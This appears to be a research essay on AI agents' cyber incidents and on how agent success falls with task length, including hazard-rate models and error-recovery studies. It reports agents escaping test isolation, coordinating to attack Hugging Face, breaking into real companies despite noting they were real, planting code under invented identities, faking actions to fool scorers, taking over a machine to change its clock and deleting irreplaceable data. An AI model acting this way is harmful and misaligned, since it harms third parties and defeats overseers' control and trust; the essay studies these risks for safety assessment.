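In four cases between September 2025 and July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations even though such systems still failed at many long tasks. They achieved more than we would expect if premise 1 were right and a serious attack needed a long, unbroken chain of steps. This was possible because retrying or using many agents can make up for frequent failures.

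### Persistence, numbers and reliability

Reliability is the chance that an agent does a given job correctly. Persistence is its tendency to try another way when something blocks the first. Numbers means making many runs, only a few of which have to succeed.

Suppose an attack has five obstacles in a row and an agent has a 50% chance of getting past each one on a single try. If it gives up at the first failure, it gets through in 3% of runs (0.5⁵). If it tries up to three routes at each obstacle, each with an independent 50% chance, it gets through in 51% of runs (0.875⁵). Running the agent that gives up at the first failure 23 times gives about the same chance of getting through at least once. Retries and repeated runs both raise the chance of a successful attack without making the agent better at any single step.

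An agent can also be persistent without being able to recover from its mistakes. It can work around a dozen obstacles without noticing that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Espionage with people making the decisions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks and sorting stolen data.

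That percentage describes how the group divided the work, not how long Claude could work alone. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person then spent five to 20 minutes deciding which data to take. People also decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and the group's own software kept track of each attack. Anthropic estimated the percentage from the pattern of requests to Claude, so the estimate may leave out work the operators did with other tools.

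Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is smaller when people direct the attack, because they can quickly find out whether a password works.

The campaign lasted long enough to set off Anthropic's detection systems. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts and warning victims. There is evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some networks for longer operations.

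### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each of the benchmark's 898 tasks, an agent must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the tasks have never been solved, and some of those have no solution.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

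No person directed the attack. By OpenAI's account, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Within 13 hours of getting into one machine, they had administrator access to several computer clusters. They also copied four private code repositories. OpenAI describes the systems they attacked as hardened, whereas GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. The two companies may define "hardened" differently.

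The agents never reached their goal, which was to make the automated scorer pass tasks they couldn't solve. Within hours of the first messages, they worked out how to produce the secret text that proves success on any task. But they expected the scorer to check how an agent obtained the text, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that check worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could simply have submitted the text.

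Hundreds of agents spent days acting on one false belief, and adding more agents did not correct it. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from the wrong colleague made a similar mistake, but in that case another company bore the consequences.

OpenAI gives a different motive: the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues based their view on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. On either account, the agents' failure at their assigned task did not protect Hugging Face.

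Persistence helps explain why the attack began. OpenAI had trained the main model involved, a research prototype that it didn't intend to release, to work persistently. Agents with harder tasks and more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

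Having many agents also did more than provide extra tries, because the agents could build on each other's successes. Suppose an attack has five steps and an agent has a 10% chance at each. If 20 agents work separately, the chance that any of them completes all five is 0.02%. If they share every success, so that all 20 can try each step from the furthest point anyone has reached, the chance is 52%. This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently, but their shared mistake about the scorer shows that they sometimes didn't.

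Something like this happened at Hugging Face. One agent found login details and posted them for the others, and a different agent was the first to run commands on the company's servers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which a lone agent could not have risked. Wijk and colleagues caution that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped, because it also distracted agents and some of their experiments crashed their own runs.

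Many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and other cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Noticing a failure before an agent succeeds helps defenders only if someone then stops the agent.

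### Tests that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three real organisations. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, had left them with it.

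In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained login details and several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before the hosting site's security system removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.

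An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped on its own after concluding that the target was real.

These attacks didn't need advanced skills, since the models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Persistence mattered more, as when Mythos 5 failed several times to get what it needed to open an account on the software site before it succeeded. If it had given up after the first failure, nobody would have installed the package.

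The six runs are about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. The one-in-23,500 rate doesn't measure how often Claude would succeed if it tried to break in, because most runs may never have given it a reason to look beyond the test.

Unsanctioned actions were much more common per run in AISI's July incident, in which agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks and told them to find protected data. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in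 the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve as intended.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook a real open-source software project for part of the exercise. It tried to get harmful code into the project, invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to the maintainers under false names. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours of this run. An outside user warned the maintainer, according to SC Media, and the maintainer refused the code. The agent briefly gained access to an isolated computer on which a user suspicious of the code had tested it.

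Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the final version of the plan's code also wouldn't have worked outside AISI's test network, because it relied on an address that existed only there. Earlier versions could have done harm if the maintainer had accepted them. AISI writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

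AISI names the agents' persistence as one cause, but the agents were also following instructions. A reader commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the prompt's instructions not to give up if the first approach failed and to try different methods. The same reader says none of the Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions solved the task. Schneier, a security expert who has read the prompt, thinks the models found loopholes in the rules and didn't break them.

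### Accidents during ordinary work

Unreliability can also cause harm, as it did when an agent deleted a company's live database. Some of the damage at OpenAI was of this kind. Days before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic to an internal software store that the store stopped working. OpenAI does not suggest that the agents intended this.

Persistence can make accidents worse. An agent that stops when it can't complete a step leaves the problem for a person to solve, but one that keeps looking for another way may use access that nobody meant it to have. In an example from OpenAI, an agent in training had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took full control of the computer it was running on and changed the time directly. The training process rewarded it for this, which makes similar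 behaviour more likely.

Better reliability may not reduce the total number of accidents. If the accident rate per run halves while people start ten times as many runs, there will be five times as many accidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Nobody has published a count of total runs, so this figure is of little use for estimating how often such incidents happen.

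### Harm before reliability

The cases differ in how much they depended on persistence, numbers and reliability.

| Case | Persistence | Numbers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Little evidence either way | About 30 targets for a handful of break-ins | People supplied it by checking results |
| Hugging Face | Needed to get out of the test | Needed for pooling what agents found | Not needed for the break-in |
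| Anthropic's three organisations | Needed for the software package | Not needed for a break-in, but many runs made a rare event likely | Not needed against weak security |
| AISI's tests | Kept the most serious attempt going | One run made the most serious attempt | Its absence helped to stop the attack |
| Deleted database | Not needed | Not needed, but more runs mean more accidents | Its absence caused the harm |

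None of the attacks depended on an agent that could reliably finish a long job alone. Premise 1 is therefore false for break-ins, or at least the chain can be much shorter and more broken than the premise implies. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the attack's investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last one. OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyber operations need continuous human direction.

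However, none of these break-ins was grave in the sense used in safety cases, for example an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and none involved an agent working alone for months. The espionage campaign depended on people's decisions every few hours, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and AISI's most serious run lasted a day and a half. An agent that sabotaged an organisation for months would have to keep its deception consistent for far longer than the agents in these cases did.

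But an operation can continue after the agents that began it have stopped. One agent in AISI's tests left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, agents running a different model used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator access on 19 July. Neither case required one agent to remember a long plan. These cases show that the length of a single run doesn't limit how long the harm can continue, though they don't show that agents can sustain a single scheme, because the later agents weren't carrying one out.

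Safeguards may explain why such attacks haven't happened more often in ordinary use. Three of the four cases occurred during tests in which developers or AISI had switched off protections. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But safeguards don't support the inability argument, which has to hold even when someone has removed every restriction.

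It is also only partly reassuring that all four cases were found, because we could hardly know about a case that nobody had found. Some of the four took a long time to find. AISI noticed its agents' behaviour after three days. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company found it in July only because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a search. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

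Most of these agents were not trying to hide from people, either. At least 96 of the records that Wijk and colleagues studied contain faked actions, but whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators say they may have missed subtler fakes.

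## How the chance of success falls as tasks get longer

For harms that would need an agent to work alone for months, the safety margin depends on premise 2, the claim that present models fail on long chains of steps. Researchers agree that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, but disagree about how steeply the chance of success falls. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a month-long task, the curves they use put that chance between one in 10,000 and one in ten.

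### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has N steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability p^N. At p = 99%, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps and is 6% at 276 steps.

Small changes in p, the probability of getting each step right, have large effects over a long chain. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps. Finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts corresponds to getting 96.3% of steps right, and finishing it in 6 of 10 corresponds to 98.4%. An evaluator who tried a single step 100 times would see about two failures instead of four and could easily attribute the difference to luck, although the chance of completing the attack had doubled.

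The formula p^N is only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors. The agent in the login repair made an error and fixed it, but under p^N its run would count as a failure. If an agent with p = 99% notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 ruins the task, and its chance of finishing stays above one half for 692 steps.

Errors are not independent either. If an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half, it averages 99%. It finishes 62% of 69-step tasks, when the formula gives 50%, and 50% of 276-step tasks, when the formula gives 6%. The formula therefore underestimates success on long tasks if an agent's errors cluster in certain tasks, whatever their cause.

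### A constant rate of failure

Most real tasks don't come with a count of steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the count with human working time. He proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, given no failure so far, is always the same. The minutes are those a person would need, as in METR's time horizon. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

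S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life. An atom that has lasted a thousand years is no likelier to decay tomorrow than a new one, and on this model an agent that has got through six hours of a task is no likelier to fail in the seventh than it was in the first. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's.

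Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's own curve and others worse. He judged the two about equally good overall, without running a formal test of the fit, and his curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two. Under his curve, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

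The success rate of METR's human testers fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but he also noted a more mundane explanation, that the pattern could come from combining testers of different ability in one graph.

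Some evidence comes from other kinds of task. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which used mathematical programming puzzles from a website, a constant hazard and METR's curve ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks for AI assistants and measured length by the number of actions in a reference solution, so that a failing model's extra steps didn't make a task count as longer. Success fell with length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and task type. This doesn't prove length causes failure, since longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

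### A rate of failure that falls

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) compared AI agents with whales. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents' failure rates also change over a long task, so he fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

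S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The new number k, the shape, determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as with a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. At k = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into the task.

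Hamilton found k significantly below 1 for every model. He put the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and METR's human testers at 0.37. Because k was below 1 for every model, Ord gave up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. He takes about 0.6 as typical for AI agents.

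Newer models have a much longer h but almost the same k. According to Hamilton, by February 2026 GPT-5 and Claude Opus had about the same scale as METR's human testers, but people still had a lower k. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a human-like k, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon was ordinary, and was puzzled when it didn't. He suspects there is too little data on any one model.

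If only the scale improves, all the horizons grow in proportion. In the version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord pointed out that cutting the hazard by the same factor throughout a task lengthens the horizon at every success rate by that factor. If a new model doubles the 50% horizon in this way, the task length at which an attacker succeeds one time in 20 should double too.

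### The effect on the safety margin

The table compares four curves with the same 50% horizon. METR's log-logistic curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), with β = 0.86 as before. The bottom row shows a month's work (160 hours) for an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Weibull, AI agents (k = 0.6) | Weibull, people (k = 0.37) | METR's curve (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
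| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% | 88% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| Thirteen times the horizon | 0.01% | 4% | 16% | 10% |

An agent with a falling hazard does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than an agent with a constant hazard. The constant hazard is therefore preferable both for an employer who wants short jobs done reliably and for anyone relying on the agent to fail at a month-long attack. If the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 is right, someone who assumes a constant hazard will underestimate the chance of a month-long success by a factor of about 400.

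That error can change whether a model is judged safe. If attempts are independent and the defender notices 1% of failures, a constant hazard gives the attacker a 1% chance of finishing a month-long attack before anyone notices. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 80%, and METR's curve gives 92%.

These estimates depend heavily on k. If the leading models are at the top of Hamilton's range, with k = 0.9, they have a 9% chance of success at four times the horizon and less than 0.1% on the month-long task, close to the results for a constant hazard. Ord's 0.6 is at the bottom of the same range. An assessor who wants to be cautious about attacks should use the lower value.

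The shape also affects how suddenly a danger arrives. For an agent to go from a 1% to a 50% chance of success on a task, its horizon has to double 2.7 times if the hazard is constant, and 4.6 times if k = 0.6. Occasional successes therefore start earlier when k = 0.6, which gives evaluators more warning before success becomes routine, if they run enough attempts to see a success that happens once in 100 tries.

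### Easier tasks or steadier agents

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the falling hazard in METR's curves can't establish that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task. METR runs each agent on many different tasks and doesn't test one task at several lengths, so a curve that falls slowly may only mean that some long tasks are easy.

For example, the agent that is perfect on half its tasks has a constant chance of error per step on each task. But nearly all the runs still going after 276 steps are on the tasks it always gets right, so failures become rare and the hazard seems to fall. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that the curves METR and Hamilton fitted can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, provided β or k is no greater than 1. The same curves can even come from tasks whose hazard rises.

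Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant, succeeding in two runs of a task is as hard as succeeding in one run of a task twice as long, so the length at which an agent succeeds in both of two runs half the time should be half its ordinary horizon. If k = 0.6 within each task, that length should be less than a third of the ordinary horizon. In METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate for 20 models is about 63%, which suggests that the hazard rises within tasks.

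No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. Five leading models in METR's older data had intervals entirely on the side of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs started at different times. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Nine of ten leading models had intervals entirely on the rising side across all tasks, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

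Zhao's preprint relies on assumptions that the data cannot test. One is that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one, which could be tested only by stopping the same task at several points. Another is that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed. Zhao's result would also appear if task difficulty grew faster than the time people need, even if the hazard did not rise during a run.

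None of this changes the table, which gives average success across tasks of a given length, but it does mean that trying again helps less. METR's curve gives an agent a 23% chance of success at four times its horizon, and two independent tries would raise that to 41%. With Zhao's median estimate, two tries raise it only to 30%, because failures cluster in certain tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found similar clustering in the same data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. The 80% and 92% figures in the race against a careless defender are therefore probably too high for repeated attacks on one target.

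### Human time and difficulty

All these curves rely on human time being a consistent measure of how hard a task is for an AI system. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 by re-estimating the horizons of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian adapted a method from exam marking that uses a record of which students answered which questions correctly to estimate how hard each question is and how able each student is. They treated models as students and tasks as questions, then fitted a flexible curve that converts the time a task takes a human into its difficulty. To check the method, they hid some families of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the hidden ones. It was more accurate than a version of METR's formula on all 12 of their measures,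 though most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods nearly agreed.

Task difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time humans need, except between two and 30 minutes, where it is flat. A hazard per human minute makes little sense in that range because the extra minutes add almost no risk of failure. The shape of an agent's success curve therefore depends partly on which tasks METR happened to build. The overall trend still holds, because ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian calculated without converting them into human time follow METR's plot almost exactly.

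They also warn that the rise in difficulty with task length could flatten or steepen again on tasks longer than any in the suite. If it flattened after 30 hours, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete month-long tasks almost as often as 30-hour ones, which it completes about 31% of the time by METR's curve. If it steepened, the agent's chance of completing a month-long task could be close to zero. The constant-hazard, Weibull and log-logistic curves don't allow for such a bend.

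### Where the data run out

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are almost the same where an agent succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, and most of the useful data fall in that range. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic curve for seven. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) tested how well these and several other curves predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fitting. Most did about equally well, and the best was METR's own formula with a single slope for all models.

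The curves diverge at the extremes. Telling them apart on very easy tasks means determining whether an agent fails once in 1,000 tries or once in 10,000, which Hamilton estimates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord notes that the curves differ by a factor of 20 in the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time.

The METR task suite behind all these analyses had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found no measured human time in it above 18.5 hours. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, 30 hours is only 2.5 times the horizon. At that length, the predicted chance of success is 18% under a constant hazard, 30% under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 and 31% under METR's curve. Researchers can test weaker models much further past their horizons, so the evidence about tasks far beyond a model's horizon comes mostly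 from them. An assessor has to assume that stronger models fail in the same pattern.

Failures on trivial tasks can distort the prediction for long ones, because they flatten the fitted curve and so raise the predicted chance of success on tasks far beyond the horizon. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to over two hours. By METR's formula, its chance of success on a month-long task would fall from about 18% to 6%, even though the hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one. (The 18% is higher than the table's 10% because the slope fitted to Opus 4.6 alone is shallower than 0.86.)

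Errors in the human task times also flatten the curve. METR's rough correction for these errors cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40% in most versions and tends to lengthen its 80% horizon, which makes the curve steeper. Agents may therefore do worse on very long tasks than the table suggests, though METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

Testing systems directly on month-long tasks would be more informative than fitting another curve. Evaluators would need about 110 different tasks of that length to distinguish a 4% success rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence. Timing one person on each task would take 17,600 hours, seven times the human work behind METR's original suite. Ruling out a constant hazard rate would be easier. It predicts about one success in 10,000 tries, so a few successes in 110 would be enough.

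According to Newsroom America, the human completion times for the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added are estimates. METR found that about one estimate in five in the older suite was off by more than a factor of four, so a task listed as a month's work might take a week.

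## Random slips, planning errors and failed recovery

Repeated runs help an attacker far less when an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that failed because it mistyped a file name may well succeed on the next run, but one that failed because its plan can't work may follow the same plan every time it is run on that task.

### Telling a slip from a systematic error

A random slip is an error that an agent would probably not repeat if it tried the same step again. A systematic error recurs on every attempt, or nearly every one, because the model's plan or understanding is wrong. Suppose someone could return an agent and its surroundings to the moment before an error and have it retry the step many times, and let e be the share of tries on which it makes the same error. A slip has an e below one half, usually close to zero, and a systematic error has an e of one or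 very near it. Many real errors lie in between. The chance that an error recurs on all of n tries is eⁿ, so three tries almost always get past an error with e = 0.1 but get past one with e = 0.95 only 14% of the time.

e also depends on how far back the retry starts. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply from the wrong colleague would probably wait again if restarted at turn 50, because it had recorded that it had asked Alex. It might have looked Alex up in the staff directory if restarted from the beginning. So an error can be systematic within a run but random between runs. If the error also recurs from fresh starts, it will last until someone changes the model or gives the model information it lacked.

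Evaluators can rerun a failed task from the start, and if the agent succeeds, chance played a part in the failure. They can look at where errors fall within a run, because unrelated slips should be scattered, whereas a wrong belief should produce several errors close together. They can also restore the agent to just before an error and see whether it repeats the error.

### Repeating the whole task

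Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran each task at least 30 times and split the models' errors into a consistent and an inconsistent part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much single results scatter around that average. In the study's software-repair tasks, each automatic test scored 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it didn't. A model that passes a test in a share p of its runs has an error of 1 − p, which divides into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the error, which for a single test equals p. Over many such tests, it is the expected share of failed tests that would pass on a fresh run.

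METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours allow the same calculation. The agent had mixed results on a third of those tasks. If it succeeds half the time on that third, two thirds of its failures happen on tasks it never solves, and a fresh run after a failure succeeds only 17% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. Incoherence, the inconsistent share of the error, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need long reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also divided the runs of each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more inconsistent, although its accuracy was about the same. Of two models that pass half of their tests, one that passes the same half on every run has an incoherence of 0, while one with an even chance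 on every test has an incoherence of 50%.

Longer reasoning may not itself make models less consistent. When the researchers gave them a larger allowance for reasoning, every model except Sonnet 4 became slightly more consistent. A model that reasons for longer than usual on a question may just be struggling with it.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal before they could pursue it reliably over many steps.

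Averaging several answers to the same question reduces only the inconsistent part of a model's error, its variance. With o4-mini on science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias did not change. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging 32 answers nearly halves the error, and further answers hardly help. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo what it has already changed.

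The researchers conclude that advanced AI systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. This goes further than their measurements, which cover outcomes rather than goals. An agent that consistently pursued a harmful goal but had patchy skills would also score as inconsistent. The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained models towards a badly specified goal.

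### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied where errors occur within 2,518 agent runs. Of these, 1,851 came from command-line tasks (which they call computer use), 565 from repairs to real software and 102 from analyses of biological data. The software and command-line agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and three open-weight models, and took about 30 steps on average and 200 at most.

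A step counted as a mistake if it met three conditions. The agent had to commit to something, not just read a file. The decision had to be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. And it had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two people marked it independently in every run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first.

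| | Software repair | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Agent still solves the task after its first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Failed run ends on a step that looks correct | 71% | 88% |

Errors cluster strongly. The agents got 4% of all software steps and 11% of all command-line steps wrong, but their error rates right after a wrong step were several times higher. If errors were independent slips, the rates would be the same.

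Clustering doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Suppose no error affects any other, and an agent gets 1% of steps wrong in nine runs out of ten and half of its steps wrong in the tenth, because that task is too hard for it. Across all the runs, it would get 3.6% of steps wrong after a correct step and 42.5% after a wrong one. These rates are close to what Rahman and colleagues measured for software.

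Studies reviewed by Wang and colleagues give better evidence that errors cause later errors. In one experiment, researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier work, and accuracy on later steps fell. In another data set, a single departure from the usual sequence of tool calls raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would also depart from it, even with the same model and task. Some of the clustering in the 2,518 runs, though, probably comes from hard tasks.

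The mistakes that start a failure differ from those that follow. Rahman and colleagues had two Gemini models sort 6,967 mistakes into types. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is present may then issue many invalid commands. Correcting each command would leave the assumption in place, so the most frequent type of error isn't necessarily the one that caused the failure. The two models agreed moderately well on these broad groups and poorly on the finer types within them.

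### Recovery and silent failure

Agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs after making a first mistake. Rahman and colleagues count a run as a recovery only if the whole task succeeds, because an agent can return to sensible-looking steps while still building on a bad result. The average combines very different rates for software repair and command-line tasks, which supplied about three quarters of the runs with a first mistake.

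Software agents overlooked their mistakes in their reasoning 76% of the time, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. Command-line agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed a mistake recovered almost exactly as often as those that didn't. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to feedback. In software tasks, a failing test often reveals an error and a passing test confirms the fix. Command-line tasks less often offer such a check.

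The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by adding or removing feedback for the same task. Mistakes in the command-line tasks may be harder to recover from, or the annotators may have marked milder errors in the software tasks. In software, 44% of solved runs contained a marked mistake, compared with 23% on the command line. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery as directional.

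The paper also presents a typical pattern in which the agent doesn't recover from its first mistake, doesn't notice it and carries on. All three happened together in only 13.7% of the runs with a first mistake, less than the 19% (0.695 × 0.385 × 0.726) expected if they were unrelated. About 43% of failed runs had no decisive first mistake, and the agent failed gradually through several weak decisions.

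In about 84% of failed software and command-line runs, the last step looked correct. This is partly true by definition, because a run with no marked mistake can only end on a correct step. If the 84% includes those runs, the last step looked correct in roughly 72% of the other failures, so most failures still ended with no sign that anything was wrong.

Some runs that passed their final check had also done damage. In one of them, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which Gemini model judged them.

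AI monitors are poor at finding where a run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in failed runs. The best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of command-line runs, although a small model trained for this task did better.

### Restoring an earlier state

Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs that they selected themselves, in which teams of AI agents worked mostly on research questions that require looking things up. For each run, they recorded where the fault that led to the failure began, what evidence could have exposed it, and whether restoring the agents to an earlier state would have helped.

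The fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 42% of runs, it was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made up something, such as a fact or the result of a check it never ran. The fault was usually a mistaken belief about the task that the agents passed to one another as they worked.

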